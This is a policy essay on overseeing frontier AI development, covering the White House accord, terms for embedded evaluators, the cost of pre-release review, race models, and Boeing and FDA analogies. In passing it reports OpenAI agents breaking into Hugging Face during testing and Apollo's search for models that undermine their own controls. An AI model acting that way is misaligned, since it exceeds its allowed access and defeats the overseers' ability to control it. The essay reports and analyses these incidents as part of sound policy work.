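California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He also accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The pauses are some evidence against the accusation about the company's priorities, but not against the alleged loss of control.

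The pauses also may not have slowed development overall. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down. At the time, METR was gathering the evidence that his company had sped up. In November, Anthropic was also preparing to go public, which gives a company another reason to show rapid progress.

### The White House Accord

The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

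- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure that problems get fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on them

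The accord creates no legal duty, though a signatory that ignored it might damage its reputation or its relations with the White House. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted, however, that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

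According to Crowell & Moring, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, will work with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. If its 120-day deadline runs from the announcement, its report is due at the start of February 2027. The force may recommend something stronger, but nothing in the accord depends on its report.

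CNA reports that officials and the companies set dates for all four layers at their meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance.

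The dates make the accord easier to check, because a reporter can ask each company in January who its auditor is. But the auditors could be in place a month before the minimum standards, and at first they may be able to check only whether a company follows its existing rules.

The accord also doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Auditors check whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass, as it could in the Illinois audits.

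### What makes an auditor independent?

An auditor's independence depends on who pays for its work, what it has a right to see, who decides what it may publish, and who can end the arrangement. The accord's four clauses leave all of this to each company and its auditor.

More specifically, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and use some of its internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its evaluators. Such arrangements can differ considerably, as shown by the terms for METR at Anthropic and those for Transluce at OpenAI, which are given in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

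| Question | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | METR takes no payment but accepts free access and use of models | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| What can it see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Selected models, tests and records, for six weeks |
| What is off limits? | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything else, unless OpenAI agrees to a request |
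| Who controls publication? | METR, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on models it uses only internally |

Refusing payment removes the most obvious pressure on an evaluator, but donors then have to cover the salaries, which may be hard to sustain if every large developer needs an audit each year. Other ties to a developer can matter as much as fees. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the work looks a lot like contract work. It may well make models safer, but the public should not treat it as an audit.

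Anthropic's arrangement gives outside evaluators much more access than OpenAI's. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic, but Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's pilots fall short. Transluce agrees that its own access isn't comparable to an employee's, although it expects a broader assessment in early 2027.

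Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI will choose which employees the team may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This is a serious limit, because OpenAI may not choose the employee with the most worrying information. An evaluator can partly make up for such limits by reporting what it couldn't see. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for Apollo to explain the limits of its work.

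Publication has caused the most argument. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible during the talks and now plans three levels of access. Evaluators at the two higher levels can publish without its permission and can publicly challenge redactions. Evaluators at the lowest level need its permission to publish. They include SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report.

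METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which began before the embedding, shows how such rules work in practice. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, so readers know that an outside group disagreed with Anthropic, but they can't check METR's reasoning.

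Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. That is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but a much weaker one for keeping it from a regulator bound to secrecy.

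OpenAI's terms are stricter in two ways. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish what it finds, and these internal models are the ones regulators know least about. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and if it refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

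Neither Transluce's published terms nor the accord's clauses state who can end these arrangements early. A company rarely needs to dismiss an evaluator on a short pilot, since it can wait a few weeks and not renew. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who reviews them, so evaluators, like the auditors in Illinois, have a reason to please the company. A multi-year contract that the company could end only for stated reasons and with public notice would reduce that pressure. Under the accord, a company could change its auditor every year and still keep its promise.

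An independent evaluator can't hold back a model itself, so it also needs someone to act on its warnings. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes there directly. In 2024, OpenAI gave that committee the authority to delay releases. METR can publish its view that Anthropic has crossed a threshold, but Anthropic decides what to do about it.

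## Does review before release cost competitiveness?

A company that holds a model back because of an evaluator's warning loses time while its rivals carry on. Critics of review think this delay, repeated at every release, could endanger a country's lead in AI.

### The case against waiting

Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known version of this argument at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where he said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. According to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". VOA's *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*, an editorial from the US government's broadcaster, repeated his warning that a new industrial revolution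 would never come "if overregulation deters innovators from taking the risks necessary".

Vance's examples were European laws on online content and data protection, not model testing. Daniel Castro, who leads the technology policy think tank ITIF, raised the same worry about testing in May 2026, after the US testing centre signed agreements with three more developers. He warned that oversight before release could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley", as Carvao (2026) reports in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*.

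Compliance can also favour large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over billions of dollars in revenue. Vance told governments to consider, when a dominant company asks for safety rules, "whether it's for the benefit of the incumbent". Secrecy adds to the advantage because the White House showed its review framework mainly to large developers, as Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

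Companies also worry about leaks. Evaluators may see an unreleased model with its safeguards off, which a developer would never show a competitor. If they test the model on the developer's own computers, the weights can stay there, but the evaluators still learn what the model can do and roughly when it will come out.

For governments, the most important argument against review before release is that it helps foreign rivals catch up. If a Chinese developer launches as soon as its model is ready, each day of American review shortens the American lead.

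### How much is 30 days?

The longest review under the US order is 30 days. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, gives a rough idea of how much a 30-day delay matters. The top model on the index has kept its place for a median of about seven weeks, so 30 days is about 60% of a typical stay. The best open models trail the best closed ones by roughly four months, and 30 days is about a quarter of that. The top score has been rising by about 14 points a year, or about 1.2 points every 30 days.

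The most alarming figure, 60%, applies only to a company that waits while its rivals don't. If every leading developer waits 30 days, the model that will overtake the leader also arrives 30 days later, so the leader still leads for seven weeks.

The comparison with open models is a better guide to the national lead, because many of the strongest open models come from China. If every American model comes out 30 days late, the lead shrinks once, from four months to three, and later releases don't shrink it further. It would keep shrinking only if the wait also slowed work on the next model, for example by reducing the company's revenue or user feedback. The company can use the finished model internally during the wait, so much of its research can continue.

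These figures also hold only if the company would otherwise have launched on the first day of the review. If it plans 42 days of its own safety tests and gives officials the model after 14, a 30-day review ends on day 44 and delays the release by two days. A government review of GPT-6 Astra in the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning and the release need not have added much delay.

An unpredictable review can hurt a company more than its average length suggests. If nine reviews in ten take 15 days and the tenth takes 90, the average is 22.5 days. But a company that promises customers a date must either allow for 90 days every time or break its promise once in ten launches. A firm deadline would probably help developers more than a shorter average review. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, accepts reviews that take "a few days or a few weeks" but objects to "a bloated bureaucracy". Carvao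 wants Congress to set time limits, protect trade secrets and give companies a right of appeal.

### Late arrivals in Europe

Companies have sometimes launched models in Europe later than in the United States, or not at all. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, examines 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation.

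The main cause of delay, however, was data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that any other law, including the AI Act, had delayed a release. That finding is preliminary, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

The delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market. The EU once waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the top-ranked model, though European developers could build on it from the start. Britain, which has its own testing institute, never waited for the top-ranked model.

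This is fairly good evidence that European customers lose little time to safety rules, but much weaker evidence about developers, because GovAI compares Europe with the United States. If a test in London or Washington delays a launch everywhere, the comparison doesn't show the delay.

### Who estimated the cost of compliance?

The lowest estimates come from The Future Society, a group that wanted stricter rules. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates the cost of complying with a European Parliament draft of the AI Act, the most demanding version then under negotiation. It assumes that a developer needs five extra staff for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, pays for a second outside evaluation after failing the first, and sets up a quality management system. For a model the size of GPT-4, the estimated cost is about €1 million, or 0.22% of an estimated investment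 of €457 million.

The Future Society calls these back-of-the-envelope calculations. They count the full price of the chips as an investment in a single model, which lowers the percentage, although a company can reuse the chips. If the same chips trained four models, the share for GPT-4 would rise to about 0.7%. The final Act and its Code of Practice also differ from the draft, so a developer's costs today could be different.

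The group's numbers support Vance's point about incumbents. Compliance costs 1.34% of the investment in the smallest models it considers and 0.07% in the largest, because some costs are the same whatever the model's size. The relative burden is 19 times as heavy for the small developer, though a cost of 1.34% is unlikely to stop anyone from building a model.

The American estimates come mostly from critics of regulation. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, examines the rule that would have implemented President Biden's reporting requirement. Officials expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or 333 hours each if all 15 had to report. Industry groups called that far too low. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, prompted three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate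 the first year's work, which produced figures of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. One of these is below the official figure and another is close to it, though Rinehart suspects that officials systematically underestimate such costs.

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) used a similar method, asking chatbots to estimate how long complying with New York's RAISE Act would take. The estimates were 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. They were based on an early version of the bill, which required audits that the final law doesn't. They are also guesses, because the chatbots had no records from companies that had done the work.

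Even if these guesses are far too low, the cost would be a small share of a large developer's revenue. If the true figure were ten times the highest guess, or 28,100 hours, at $200 an hour, a developer just above New York's $500 million revenue threshold would pay $5.6 million, about 1.1% of its revenue. The extra cost is probably even lower, because the state laws that passed mostly match what the industry already does, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS.

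The cost of paperwork is therefore a weak argument against review, at least for frontier companies. Safeguards can cost far more. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, requires roughly 20% extra computing, but OpenAI would have needed it with or without a government review.

### Accidents and shutdowns also cost time

OpenAI halted training twice, after the incidents of July and September, for a total of 25 days, which is close to the length of the longest review under the US order. The halts may have set OpenAI back more than a review of the same length, because a halt in training delays the next model, while a review delays only a finished one. But a review just before release would not have prevented the halts, because both incidents happened during development.

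Customers also need to know that a model will still be available next month, and the Fable 5 shutdown gave them reason to doubt it. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. This lends some support to the Democratic senators' warning that sudden limits could drive customers towards Chinese models, some of which they can run on their own computers.

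Carvao argues that narrow, fast and expert-led testing can help companies build trust. That seems right, but only if officials respect the results. The tests before Fable 5's launch didn't prevent its shutdown. A company has little commercial reason to accept a delay if the review gives it no protection afterwards.

### Racing to the precipice

Critics and supporters of review both say that AI companies are in a race. The critics want their own side to move faster, while the supporters fear that everyone will skimp on safety. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the supporters' concern.

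In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, c, between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

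In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose that all the teams have chosen the same s and one of them considers cutting it by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The teams have no reason to change their safety once the gain equals the loss, which gives:

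s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

When the importance of skill (μ) and the enmity between teams (e) both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety and five choose 0.4. A higher μ also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than the speed a team gains by taking fewer precautions.

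In another version, every team knows everyone's capability, and the winner's safety level depends on how close its rivals are. The strongest team always wins, but it has to cut its safety until competing is no longer worthwhile for the second team. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a team that leads by 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and a team that leads by only 0.1 chooses 0.1.

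More rivals don't always raise the chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the most risk, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams. When μ is 5 and e is 0.5, the formulas give a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements that would let teams move away from this outcome. Suppose a law requires two teams to keep s at 0.9. Both scores fall by the same amount, so each team still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 10%. With e = 1, each team's expected value rises from 0.25 to 0.45. A common rule can therefore leave every competitor better off without changing its chance of winning.

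A rule that binds only one team is a harder case. The paper doesn't work it out, but the results follow from its assumptions. If one team must keep s at 0.9 and the other knows this, the free team does best with a safety level of about 0.75. The free team then wins 64% of the time, so critics are right that the regulated team loses its even chance. But the free team has less reason to cut corners than it had against an unregulated rival, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 20%. The regulated team's expected value also rises, from 0.25 to about 0.33, because its own AI is much less likely to end in disaster.

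These numbers depend on the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner and that the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. Today's developers overtake each other every few weeks and all keep selling. Some safety work also makes a product more attractive, so it may not slow a company down. The model fits better if a company believes the first developer to reach some level of capability will win almost everything.

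A newer paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), weakens some of these assumptions by letting two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. Firms that are level with each other can both pause when their models are not too far ahead of safety research, but they race if the gap is larger. Faster safety progress, a greater danger of disaster and more patient firms all favour restraint. But firms may still race even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI.

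The two models differ on how information about capabilities affects risk-taking. In the 2013 paper, teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). This makes sense because firms that compete over a long period can slow down together only if each can tell that the other is slowing down. A trusted evaluator with access to both firms could confirm this without revealing either's secrets to the other.

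People also behave somewhat like the teams in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. An experimental game is very different from a company's board, but the result suggests that a reviewer should watch developers who are trying to catch up as closely as the leader.

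### Does China wait?

Chinese developers face a review before they launch some services. Under rules from 2023, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm if its generative AI service has "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization". The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, manages the registries, as Carvao explains.

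Those criteria concern a service's influence on the public. Carvao describes the system as deeply tied to information control, content restrictions and state supervision. Under the criteria, the flaw-finding model from earlier would need a review if it were released as a public chatbot, because of what it might tell people about politics, but its hacking skills alone would not trigger one.

It is hard to tell how much the rule slows Chinese developers. They trail the American leaders, but their more limited access to advanced chips could also explain the gap. The rule also applies to services for the public, so a company can apparently train a model and use it internally before filing anything. Still, China has required review before launch since 2023, and its developers have evidently remained competitive. They have produced many of the open models that trail the frontier by only about four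 months.

Chinese developers therefore do wait for review, but mainly for a check on content. A test of hacking or weapons skills could take more or less time. American officials also can't rely on the Chinese review to stop a model that is politically harmless but very good at breaking into networks.

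## Which safeguards can be kept without blocking release?

A government can ask AI companies for nine safeguards without blocking the release of their models. Laws in Europe and some American states already include several of them. The safeguards differ mainly in how long they delay a launch and how early they can reveal a danger.

| Safeguard | Power the reviewer uses | Delay before public release | When it can reveal a problem |
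|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case before a large training run | Inspecting documents | None, if the company writes it while planning the run | Before training |
| Notice and a filed risk report | Receiving reports | None, or the length of a waiting period | Just before release |
| Testing with a fixed deadline | Testing the model | Up to the deadline | Before release |
| Staged release | Receiving reports | The length of the partner stage | While partners use the model |
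| Conditions on access | Stopping some uses | The time needed to build the protections | Before or after release |
| Yearly external audit | Inspecting documents | None | Up to a year late |
| Incident reporting | Receiving reports | None | After something has gone wrong |
| Whistleblower protection | Receiving reports | None | Whenever an employee notices |
| Withdrawal under published criteria | Stopping the model | None | After release |

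### Reports before training and release

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Before a large training run, the developer of the flaw-finding model would explain what it expects the model to be able to do, how it will contain the model during tests, and what result would make it stop. Officials could then ask, for example, why the test machines have a route to the internet, which would have been a useful question before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

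Large training runs take months to plan, so a developer can write the case without delaying the run. Doing so might save time, since OpenAI lost 25 days of training to its two halts in 2026. But the developer has to write the case before anyone knows what the model can do, and would need to update it as new capabilities appear. The developer also has an interest in concluding that the run is safe. If it had to wait for officials to accept the case, the rule would amount to preclearance for training.

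A risk report comes later and covers the finished model's test results, its safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. A careful reader can notice a missing test, or a danger threshold that the developer has raised since its last model. Filing the report on launch day causes no delay, but then nobody reads it before the release. A ten-day waiting period would give people time to read it and would delay the release by at most ten days, or less if the developer files while it is still preparing the launch.

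The company decides what to include in both documents, so it can leave out a test result that officials would then not know to ask about. This happened to America's aviation regulator.

### Boeing checks its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliners, but it lets approved employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The delegated work included plans covering MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS acted on readings from one of two sensors on the outside of the plane. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes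 crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* documents four cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA failed to represent the agency's interests. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In 2016, one such employee raised concerns within Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data but didn't pass them on to the FAA.

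Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model, and senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees acting for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the rules. The Department of Transportation's inspector general agrees that both followed the established process, but found that the process didn't make Boeing's representatives independent enough and that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. These findings make it hard to dismiss the committee's criticism as partisan. They also show that a company can follow every step of a review and still produce a dangerous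 product.

The comparison with AI is closest when a company presents a new model as an update. The watchdog found that FAA guidance didn't deal adequately with new technology in existing aircraft. Europe's Code of Practice has a similar gap, since it lets developers skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. AI is also harder to review, because engineers know much more about how aircraft fail than anyone knows about how frontier models fail. But one disaster doesn't prove that delegation always fails, and the watchdog says the FAA has historically had an excellent safety record.

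The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it lacked the facts that would have justified refusing. Officials who receive risk reports on AI models therefore need the right to see the underlying test results and to question the staff who ran the tests, neither of which has to delay a release.

### Testing against a deadline

Officials can test a model themselves to look for dangers that the company missed or played down. They can be given a set number of days, after which the developer may release the model even if the tests are unfinished.

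The 30-day limit in the US order works roughly like this, but it gives developers little protection. According to the Federal Register text, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company couldn't use it to sue officials who asked for more time.

The main danger is that officials rush. Researchers have studied this most closely at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve medicines before they go on sale in the United States. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards its reviews, and in return the FDA promises to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

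Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) asked whether the deadlines had made drugs less safe. They examined 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004, 97 of them within two months of the deadline. Of those 97, 14% later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the other 216. A drug counted as having severe safety problems if it left the market or got a "black box" warning on its label.

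The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published a correction. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the corrected figures through 2005, in which 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black box warnings, but said many were also missing from the FDA's own records. The corrected percentages represent only about 13 drugs near the deadline and 11 others, so a few more errors could change the result noticeably.

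The FDA disputed both the data and the conclusion. Janet Woodcock, its head of drug evaluation, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the agency wouldn't approve a drug if it wasn't ready. She added that the agency could deny approval altogether if it had any question about safety, CTV News reported. Carpenter accepted that nobody could name a particular drug for which two more months would have made the difference.

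In a later study with more data, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that drug approvals cluster just before deadlines and that the drugs approved then have more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They suggest that deadlines do the most harm to the last stage of a review, when officials work out what the label should say and how to manage the risks. Their theory is that a missed deadline is obvious at once, while the harm from a poor decision appears slowly or never.

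Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had also written a letter about the 2008 study, was defending his own agency, but that doesn't make the objection wrong. For instance, difficult drugs may take reviewers until the deadline and also cause more harm later, even if nobody rushes.

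That explanation works less well for the findings of *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021). In several countries, approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, and the drugs approved then are associated with more hospitalizations and deaths. The date of a holiday has little to do with how hard a drug is to assess. Rushing probably does reduce safety somewhat, but how much remains in dispute.

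The comparison with AI only partly holds. Ten months is ten times as long as the American window, so AI testers have more reason to rush. They are under no pressure to approve anything, because the developer can go ahead without their approval, but this also means that an unfinished test has the same effect as a passed one. However, a developer can add a filter to a hosted model overnight, and testers can keep working after the launch.

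Testers could reduce the problem by telling the developer which tests they didn't finish and by discussing access limits well before the last few days. In the Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen and her co-authors suggest reviewing some drugs approved in busy periods a second time before the final go-ahead. This could also work for AI. If three developers submitted models in the same week, officials could test them again while only trusted partners were using them.

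### Partners first, and conditions instead of refusal

Staged release delays the public but not the partners, who may find problems as quickly as Amazon did with Fable 5.

The partner stage has to be large enough and long enough to reveal rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million requests, and 50 partners each send it 1,000 requests a day. In 20 days they will send a million requests, which gives a 63% chance that the failure happens at least once, and somebody still has to notice it. Vetted partners also mostly use the model as intended, so they may never try what a criminal would try on the first day.

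A staged release is also of little use if the next stage starts on a fixed date regardless of what the partners find. The developer should decide in advance what it needs to learn from them before it widens access. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners, as Liu proposed for the Federation of American Scientists, would also be fairer to companies that fall behind competitors that already have access.

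When a danger is already known, officials can ask for conditions instead of refusing a release. They might accept a model that is good at hacking if the developer vets users of its cyber features, keeps logs and doesn't publish the weights. An account limit takes hours to set up, while a new classifier can take weeks.

These conditions work only if someone can enforce them against the developer. Users may also bypass the protections, or the protections may hinder honest work. A condition that nobody can meet, such as perfect guardrails, effectively bans release. A fairer condition would be one that a test can check, such as a maximum success rate for an agreed set of attacks.

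### Problems that appear after release

The day before the first 737 MAX crash, MCAS malfunctioned on the same aircraft. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the flight deck, recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches. The next day's crew faced the same malfunction without that information, and the plane crashed.

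This is the best argument for reporting near misses as well as disasters. The argument applies strongly to AI, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses and a method that fails against one customer may succeed against another. Incident reporting doesn't delay a launch, but it comes too late for the first victim. It also fails when a company doesn't know what its agents have done, or when the law counts only incidents that hurt someone. Most of the categories in the state laws have that limit, so they wouldn't cover an event like the flight before the crash, on which nobody was hurt.

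Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. One gave the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure the survey about undue pressure at Boeing. Protecting whistleblowers doesn't delay release, but it helps only if an employee knows about a danger, believes the protection is real and is covered by it. Judging by the 29% at Boeing, a quarter or more of the staff may be too frightened to speak, and the Boeing figure comes from employees whose job was to represent the regulator.

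A yearly audit can show that a company has been ignoring its own safety rules, but it is too infrequent to keep up with individual models, which overtake each other every few weeks. If the auditors come every January, a company that breaks its rules in February may go uncaught for 11 months. The auditors also need enough independence to report what they find.

If these safeguards reveal a serious danger, someone may have to withdraw the model. A power to withdraw imposes no burden before launch, but an authority can use it too late or too soon. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX 135 days after the first crash, and only after a second crash and groundings by China, the European Union and Canada. The American government shut down Fable 5 about a day after Amazon's warning, on evidence that many security experts found weak.

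Published criteria would help with both mistakes. They could specify how serious a flaw must be to justify withdrawal, what evidence officials need, how the company can reply, and what it must do to release the model again. They could also let officials disable only the dangerous feature or exempt vetted users, so that a hospital doesn't lose its defensive tools because of a flaw in the public version. Withdrawal still doesn't undo harm that has already happened.

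### One model under three designs

Suppose the flaw-finding model is ready for use outside the company on day 0. The developer wants trusted partners to use it for 30 days before the public does. On day 20, someone with access finds a prompt that anyone could use to make the model attack hospital networks, and the developer takes ten days to fix the problem.

Under voluntary access, the first design, officials get the model 30 days before the partners do. Under filing and staged release, the developer sends officials a risk report on day 0 and lets the partners start at once. Under preclearance, nobody outside the developer gets the model until an authority approves it. Approval takes 60 days in this example.

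| | Voluntary 30-day access | Filing with staged release | Preclearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners get the model | Day 30 | Day 0 | Day 60 |
| Public gets the model | Day 60 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
| Who has it on day 20, besides the developer | Officials | Partners | The authority |
| Partners' access if the developer fixes the flaw | Day 30, as planned | Suspended from day 20 to day 30 | Day 70 |
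| Public release if the developer fixes the flaw | Day 60, as planned | Day 40 | Day 100 |
| If the developer refuses to fix it | Partners get the flawed model on day 30 | The public gets the flawed model on day 30 | Nobody gets it |

With voluntary access, officials find the flaw before any customer has the model, but only if the developer gives them the full 30 days. If it gives them three days, the partners get the model on day 3 and the public on day 33. If it declines to give access, the dates are the same as with filing, but officials don't receive a report.

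Filing gets the model to everyone soonest, and the partners have 20 days to notice the problem in real use, but they are exposed to it while they do. The developer could be required to update its report before widening access, but under this design nobody can stop it from going ahead.

Preclearance is the slowest option partly because the example uses an invented 60-day review. If the authority took 30 days, partners and the public would get a sound model on the same dates as with voluntary access. The power to refuse would then add time only when the authority used it. That power would matter most if the developer and officials disagreed about how serious a flaw was, as they did over Fable 5. But if the authority overestimated the danger, it would hold back a safe model and the patches that model could have produced.

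The results change if the flaw appears on day 40. With filing, the public has already had the model for ten days. The developer can correct a hosted version, though attackers may have used the flaw by then. If it published the weights on day 30, it can't correct the copies others have downloaded. With voluntary access, the model is still with partners, and with preclearance, only the company and the authority have it.

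### What these safeguards can't do

Incident reports, audits and withdrawal all depend on being able to correct a mistake, so publishing a model's weights is the clearest limit on these safeguards. A developer could first offer the model as a hosted service for several months, giving users time to find flaws while the developer can still fix them. But companies don't have to wait, and they may have good commercial reasons to publish the weights on the first day.

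A review timed to release also comes too late to prevent harm during training or testing. Only the safety case, incident reporting and whistleblower protection cover that period, and all three rely on the company or its staff to tell officials what is happening.

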